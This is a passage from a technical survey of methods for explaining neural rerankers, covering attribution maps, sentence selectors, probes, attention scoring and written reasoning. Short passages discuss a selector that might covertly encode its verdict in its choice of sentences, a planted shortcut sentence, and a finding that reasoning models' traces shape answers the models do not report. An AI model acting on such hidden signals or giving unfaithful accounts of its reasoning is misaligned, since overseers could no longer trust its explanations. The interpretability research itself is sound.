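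### Does MiniLM look for reasons to reject a passage?

Vast and colleagues also suspect that MiniLM detects signs of irrelevance rather than relevance. They paired a query with an unrelated passage, blocked all attention except from [CLS] to itself, and raised that weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.14 for monoBERT-large and 0.73 for monoBERT-base, whose probability did not rise steadily. A MiniLM trained with harder negative examples predicted "relevant" at every weight. Some of MiniLM's heads also attend more between the query and passage when the passage is irrelevant.

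They infer that MiniLM may treat a passage as relevant unless it finds evidence to the contrary, though they call this result preliminary. The experiment with the [CLS] weight used a single query and passage and put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The contrast with monoBERT is also less clear than it seems, because Vast and colleagues found in the 2024 study that removing monoBERT's "not relevant" neurons did the most damage.

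The same scores can fit both the matching circuit that Lu and colleagues found in MiniLM and the suspicion that the model penalizes missing query words. Suppose that for the query "alkaline water", matching "alkaline" is worth 6 points and matching "water" is worth 2. A model could start at 0 and add points for each match, or start at 8 and subtract points for each missing word. Both procedures give every passage the same score, so under both, deleting "alkaline" from a passage lowers its score by 6 points.

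But the choice between these procedures can change an IBA map. If the score is low when every position contains noise, IBA has to let information from the matching words through to preserve a prediction of "relevant". If the score is already high with only noise, IBA can block information from every position, and the map for a highly relevant passage will be almost blank. Integrated gradients have a similar problem when the neutral input already scores high.

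Researchers can check for this before computing any maps by replacing all the token vectors at the chosen layer with noise for a few hundred pairs and looking at the resulting scores. They need to repeat the check for each kind of blank input because monoBERT scores a fully padded text much higher than an empty one.

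## Explanations that rerankers supply themselves, as selected words or written reasons

The methods described so far explain a reranker after training. Some rerankers produce their own explanation each time they score a text, either by selecting a few sentences and scoring only those, or by writing out their reasoning before judging the text's relevance.

### Selecting sentences before scoring

*Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2021) introduces Select-And-Rank, a reranker for long documents. Its selector scores every sentence in a document against the query and keeps the *k* highest as the explanation. A ranker built on BERT-base then computes the relevance score from the query and those sentences, kept in their original order.

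Leonhardt and colleagues tried two selectors. The linear one averages the word vectors of the query and of each sentence, passes both averages through one linear layer and takes their dot product. The other runs an LSTM over the whole document before it scores the sentences.

The selector is hard to train because a sentence is either in or out. If a sentence just misses the top *k*, raising its score slightly doesn't change the ranker's input, so the gradient is zero. Leonhardt and colleagues get around this in three steps:

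1. They add random noise, −log(−log *u*) with *u* uniform between 0 and 1, to the logarithm of each sentence's weight. Taking the top *k* of these noisy values amounts to drawing *k* sentences by lot, with better odds for higher weights, so training also tries sentences that the selector doesn't yet prefer.
2. They replace the top *k* with a smooth version. A softmax over the noisy values gives each sentence a share of the first pick. The procedure then lowers each value according to the share already received and repeats the softmax, for *k* rounds in all. A sentence's weight is the sum of its shares.
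3. The ranker reads the *k* sentences with the largest weights, with their word vectors unchanged. On the way back, the gradients are those for vectors multiplied by the sentence's weight, a trick known as the straight-through estimator.

For example, if three sentences have noisy values of 2, 1 and 0, and *k* = 2, the first softmax gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second gives 0.45, 0.38 and 0.17, so the weights are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26. The ranker reads only the first two sentences, but the third still gets a training signal because the weights always add up to 2. After training, the selector drops the noise and takes the *k* highest scores.

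The table gives nDCG@20 on three document collections. The rankers in the last two rows trained on ordinary truncated documents, without a selector.

| Text the ranker reads | TREC 2019 | Core17 | ClueWeb09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the document, up to 512 tokens | 0.581 | 0.419 | 0.313 |
| 20 sentences, linear selector | 0.597 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| 20 sentences, LSTM selector | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.292 |
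| 20 sentences with the highest BM25 scores | 0.568 | 0.412 | 0.297 |
| 20 random sentences | 0.492 | 0.345 | 0.236 |

Selection costs little or nothing in ranking quality. But the trained selectors are not significantly better than choosing sentences by BM25 either.

### What the construction guarantees

Once the selector has chosen its sentences, no other sentence can affect the score. This guarantee is exact, whereas IBA's guarantee for low attributions depends on the added noise. But it is too weak to show that the selected sentences are the reasons for the score, because it holds equally when the ranker's input is the 20 random sentences in the last row.

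The selection also doesn't show which of its sentences mattered. About half the sentences in these collections have fewer than 25 tokens, so 20 of them together can be as long as BERT's usual input. Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker may use only some of the selected text. Anand and colleagues class such models as partially interpretable because the part that scores the text remains opaque. An engineer who wants more detail would still have to run IBA or a similar method on the selected sentences.

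MS MARCO passages are so short that selecting *k* = 20 sentences would keep the whole text. The selected sentences could explain the ranking only if *k* were 1 or 2. On collections of short texts, ranking quality levelled off above a certain *k* and fell as *k* approached 1.

Other sets of sentences may work just as well as the selected one. For more than 90% of the query–document pairs on TREC 2019, some of the selected text lay beyond ordinary BERT's input limit, yet ordinary BERT ranked about as well, evidently because documents repeat information.

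The ranker's restricted input says nothing about why the selector chose these sentences. For the linear selector, an exact answer is available. With *n* query tokens **q**<sub>i</sub>, *m* sentence tokens **s**<sub>j</sub> and a weight matrix *W*, a sentence's score is, apart from any constant terms,

$$w=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(W\mathbf{q}_i)\cdot(W\mathbf{s}_j)$$

This is a sum with one term for each pair of a query word and a sentence word, much like BM25's sum over matching words. The LSTM selector cannot be broken down this way.

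Training the selector and ranker together also risks teaching the selector to signal the answer through its choice of sentences. Suppose the LSTM selector reads a whole document, then picks sentences with numbers if it judges the document relevant and sentences without numbers otherwise. The ranker would learn to treat numbers as a sign of relevance. It would rank well and depend on the selected sentences, but those sentences need not contain the evidence the selector used.

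The linear selector is much less able to use such a code, because it scores each sentence without reading the others. It also ranked about as well as the LSTM, so avoiding the risk doesn't seem to make the ranking worse. A reranker trained without the selector can't have learned a code, so one test, which Leonhardt and colleagues do not report, would be to give it the selected sentences and see how much worse the ranking gets.

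### Tests of the selected sentences

In the closest thing to a removal test, Leonhardt and colleagues removed the selector's highest-scoring sentences from the 20 and reranked the documents. This hurt the ranking more than removing random sentences did, so the ranker depends more on the sentences the selector prefers, at least on average.

They also planted a shortcut by putting the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" at the start of every relevant document in the training and test data. The reranker learned to use it and placed a relevant document first for every query. The selector gave the planted sentence its highest score in nearly all relevant documents, so anyone reading the explanations would have found the fault. As with the tokens planted for classifiers, though, the sentence always marked a relevant document.

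Individual examples show how the selected sentences can help explain ordinary ranking errors. For the query "how long to hold bow in yoga", the LSTM version ranked a page fifth because of a sentence about pulling a hunting bow. In another case, the question was whether a commodore ranks higher than a rear admiral, and the linear selector had to choose five sentences from an article on rear admirals. It placed the deciding sentence 13th, so the ranker never read it and put the article 23rd. An engineer would know from this that the selector had failed, not the ranker.

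In one study, 80 participants judged relevance about as accurately from 5, 10 or 15 selected sentences as from whole documents, and took less time. Leonhardt and colleagues count this as evidence of faithfulness, but under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction it is evidence of usefulness.

They also propose using Select-And-Rank to explain an ordinary BERT ranker. Select-And-Rank reached an nDCG@20 of 0.569 using 10 of a document's first 20 sentences, while BERT reached 0.363 with its input truncated to 256 tokens. BERT's score was below the first-stage ranking's 0.487, so truncation probably hurt it in some way besides removing evidence. Two models can also rank equally well for different reasons, so similar scores would not show that Select-And-Rank explains BERT's rankings.

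### Token attribution on language-model rerankers

Many newer rerankers start from a large language model, which predicts the next token of a text. In a common design, the model takes one query and one passage as input, and its logits for two possible next tokens, "true" and "false", are compared. The difference, *z*<sub>true</sub> − *z*<sub>false</sub>, is the log-odds of relevance. Integrated gradients, LIME or Shapley values can explain this single number as they would monoBERT's logit.

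Other language-model rerankers take the whole list as input and generate the passages' identifiers in ranked order. This output is text, so there is no score to explain. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* describes a faster variant that ranks the passages by the logits of their identifiers at the first generated token, so each passage has a score again.

There is little direct evidence on token attributions for these models. The RankSHAP study included a reranker built on Llama 2, and Yalavarthi analyzed a T5 evaluator, but neither study provides a removal test like the one on monoBERT. The monoBERT results may not apply to these models.

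One reason is that tokens in these models attend only to earlier tokens. RankLlama, a reranker based on Llama 2, reads the query before the passage and computes its score from the last token, so its query positions never contain information from the passage. In a BERT cross-encoder, information from the passage can reach the query tokens. The same bottleneck highlight on "water" in the query would therefore mean different things in the two models.

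### What probes find in RankLlama

Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2024), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, looked for known ranking quantities in rerankers' neurons instead of scoring words. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLlama and two similar rerankers they trained themselves. For each query–passage pair, they averaged the token vectors in a layer, which gives 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model. They then fitted a probe, a sparse linear regression that predicts a quantity such as the number of query words in the passage.

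Chowdhury and colleagues judged each probe by *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. Probes for the number and the share of query words that appear in the passage scored 0.95 to 0.98 in all four rerankers. The probe for the average frequency of query words, adjusted for passage length, also exceeded the threshold of 0.85 in RankLlama. They found no discernible representation of BM25 scores.

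The coverage result fits the evidence that rerankers use exact matches, but it doesn't prove that RankLlama uses this count. A probe can detect information in the neurons even if the score doesn't depend on it. Running the same probe on Llama 2 before it was trained on relevance would show whether the count is related to ranking.

The result for BM25 is harder to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues computed each word's rarity within the 100 candidates for the query, not within the whole collection. A query word that occurs in 80 of the 100 would get a weight of

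ln(20.5 / 80.5) ≈ −1.37

so a match on it would lower the score, unless the program replaces negative weights. RankLlama reads one passage at a time and can't know how often a word occurs in the other 99. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes did recover the variance of tf-idf, which uses the same rarities.

Averaging over tokens may also hide a BM25-like total. If the model accumulates that total only at the last token, that token has a weight of just 1/70 in the average for a 70-token pair. The result is therefore compatible with the semantic version of BM25 that Lu and colleagues found in MiniLM.

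Chowdhury and colleagues checked their choice of last-layer neurons by using integrated gradients to estimate how much those neurons contribute to the ranking. The groups of neurons came within the 95th percentile for 79 of 100 query–passage pairs in the smaller RankLlama and 84 in the larger. This supports their choice, but integrated gradients is itself an attribution method. The check also measures contributions by changes in nDCG. Because nDCG changes only when passages swap places, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the paper doesn't explain how integrated gradients can work with it. Switching the neurons off and reranking would be a more convincing test.

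*How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) intervenes on a model's computation by copying internal values from one run into another. Chowdhury and colleagues summarise its findings as follows: early layers extract information about the query and the document, middle layers process relevance according to the instructions, and certain attention heads in later layers produce the judgement. This account doesn't identify which words decide a given score.

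### Rerankers that score by attention

Some rerankers compute scores directly from attention weights. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) introduced in-context re-ranking (ICR), which puts all the candidates into one prompt, followed by the query. For each passage token, ICR adds up the attention from the query tokens across all heads and layers. It then repeats this with a query that has no content and subtracts the result. A passage's score is the sum of these differences over its tokens.

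Suppose "neutral" receives 0.012 attention with the real query and 0.004 with the empty one, while a full stop receives 0.020 and 0.019. "Neutral" then adds 0.008 to the score and the full stop adds only 0.001, although the full stop received more attention.

A map of these attention values accounts for the score exactly, as with BM25. The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction doesn't arise, because here the attention total is the prediction. But the map can't show which words mattered, because the vector at "neutral" also contains information from earlier words, including those in earlier passages in the prompt. Each query token's attention also adds up to 1 over the prompt, so a passage's score can fall merely because a better passage is added to the list.

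The map also depends on which attention heads it includes. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) notes that a selected subset can rank better than all heads together, and *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) argues that the useful heads differ from query to query. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) uses eight heads per model, chosen on 128 queries. In these papers, heads are selected to improve rankings, and each selection gives a different map of the same text.

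*Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (2025) found that, in a language model trained to rank passages in its prompt, colons and the tokens at the end of the prompt attend sharply to particular documents. The paper hypothesizes that these tokens carry strong retrieval signals because they often come just before the relevant document's text. An attention map that left out punctuation could therefore miss where the model does its matching.

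### Written reasons

*Rank1* (2025) introduced a reranker that writes out its reasoning about a passage and then answers "true" or "false". Its training data came from more than 600,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a general language model. To a user, written reasons look like the most complete kind of explanation.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, tested whether the reasoning affects the ranking. They trained two versions of each reranker on the same judgements, one with R1's reasoning and one without. They also switched off the first version's reasoning by inserting a stock statement that it had finished thinking. The table gives nDCG@10 on MS MARCO queries and on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning.

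| Parameters, collection | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning | The same, reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, MS MARCO | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.567 |
| 3 billion, MS MARCO | 0.615 | 0.578 | 0.583 |
| 7 billion, MS MARCO | 0.624 | 0.574 | 0.588 |
| 1.5 billion, BRIGHT | 0.190 | 0.156 | 0.116 |
| 3 billion, BRIGHT | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.234 |
| 7 billion, BRIGHT | 0.310 | 0.278 | 0.308 |

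Removing the written text changes the results, so the text does affect the ranking. The largest model ranks better without it on both collections, while the smallest ranks worse without it on BRIGHT.

The harm seems to come from all-or-nothing scores. On TREC 2019, the 7-billion-parameter reranker trained without reasoning gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The version trained with reasoning gave almost none, but switching its reasoning off raised the share to 21.4%. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) likewise reports that Rank1's scores lie very close to 0 or 1. Once the written reasoning ends with the conclusion that a passage is relevant, the verdict is nearly certain. If two passages both score close to 1, their order depends on tiny differences that don't appear in the written reasons, so the reasons may explain why each passage was judged relevant but not why one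 ranks above the other.

The result is similar for larger models. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models of up to 32 billion parameters with and without R1's reasoning. The version trained without that reasoning ranked better in 20 of 21 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues also trained a reranker to give its verdict twice, before and after its reasons. The two verdicts were identical in wording, but ranking by the first gave an nDCG@10 of 0.727 on TREC 2019, against 0.682 for the second. They conclude that putting the judgement into text makes it less precise. The second verdict could also be a copy of the first, which would make it more extreme whatever the reasons were. In either case, the reranker gave its better verdict before writing any reasons.

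A reasoning text can improve a ranking without explaining it. *Re³Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) generates a reasoning text about the query and the candidate passages, then scores each passage by the attention it gets from that text in just two attention heads. Scoring by attention from the question's tokens instead lowered the share of relevant passages in the top three by 4.5 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model, although that model had been trained with the text and may perform poorly without it. Yan and colleagues judge the text only by how well it directs attention to relevant passages, regardless of whether a person could read it.

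None of these experiments tests whether the written reasons are the real grounds for a score. The closest evidence comes from general reasoning models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models on 50 questions and measured how often an expected element disappeared from the answers. It concluded that reasoning traces affect the models' outputs but that the models do not report this influence.

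A similar test would be easy to run on a reranker. If its reasons for a high score cite "seven minutes", an engineer can delete that phrase from the passage and run the reranker again. If the score stays high, the reranker didn't need the phrase it had cited. But if the new reasons cite "7 min", the passage may just have contained the answer twice, so the engineer should delete that phrase too before concluding that the first explanation was unfaithful.
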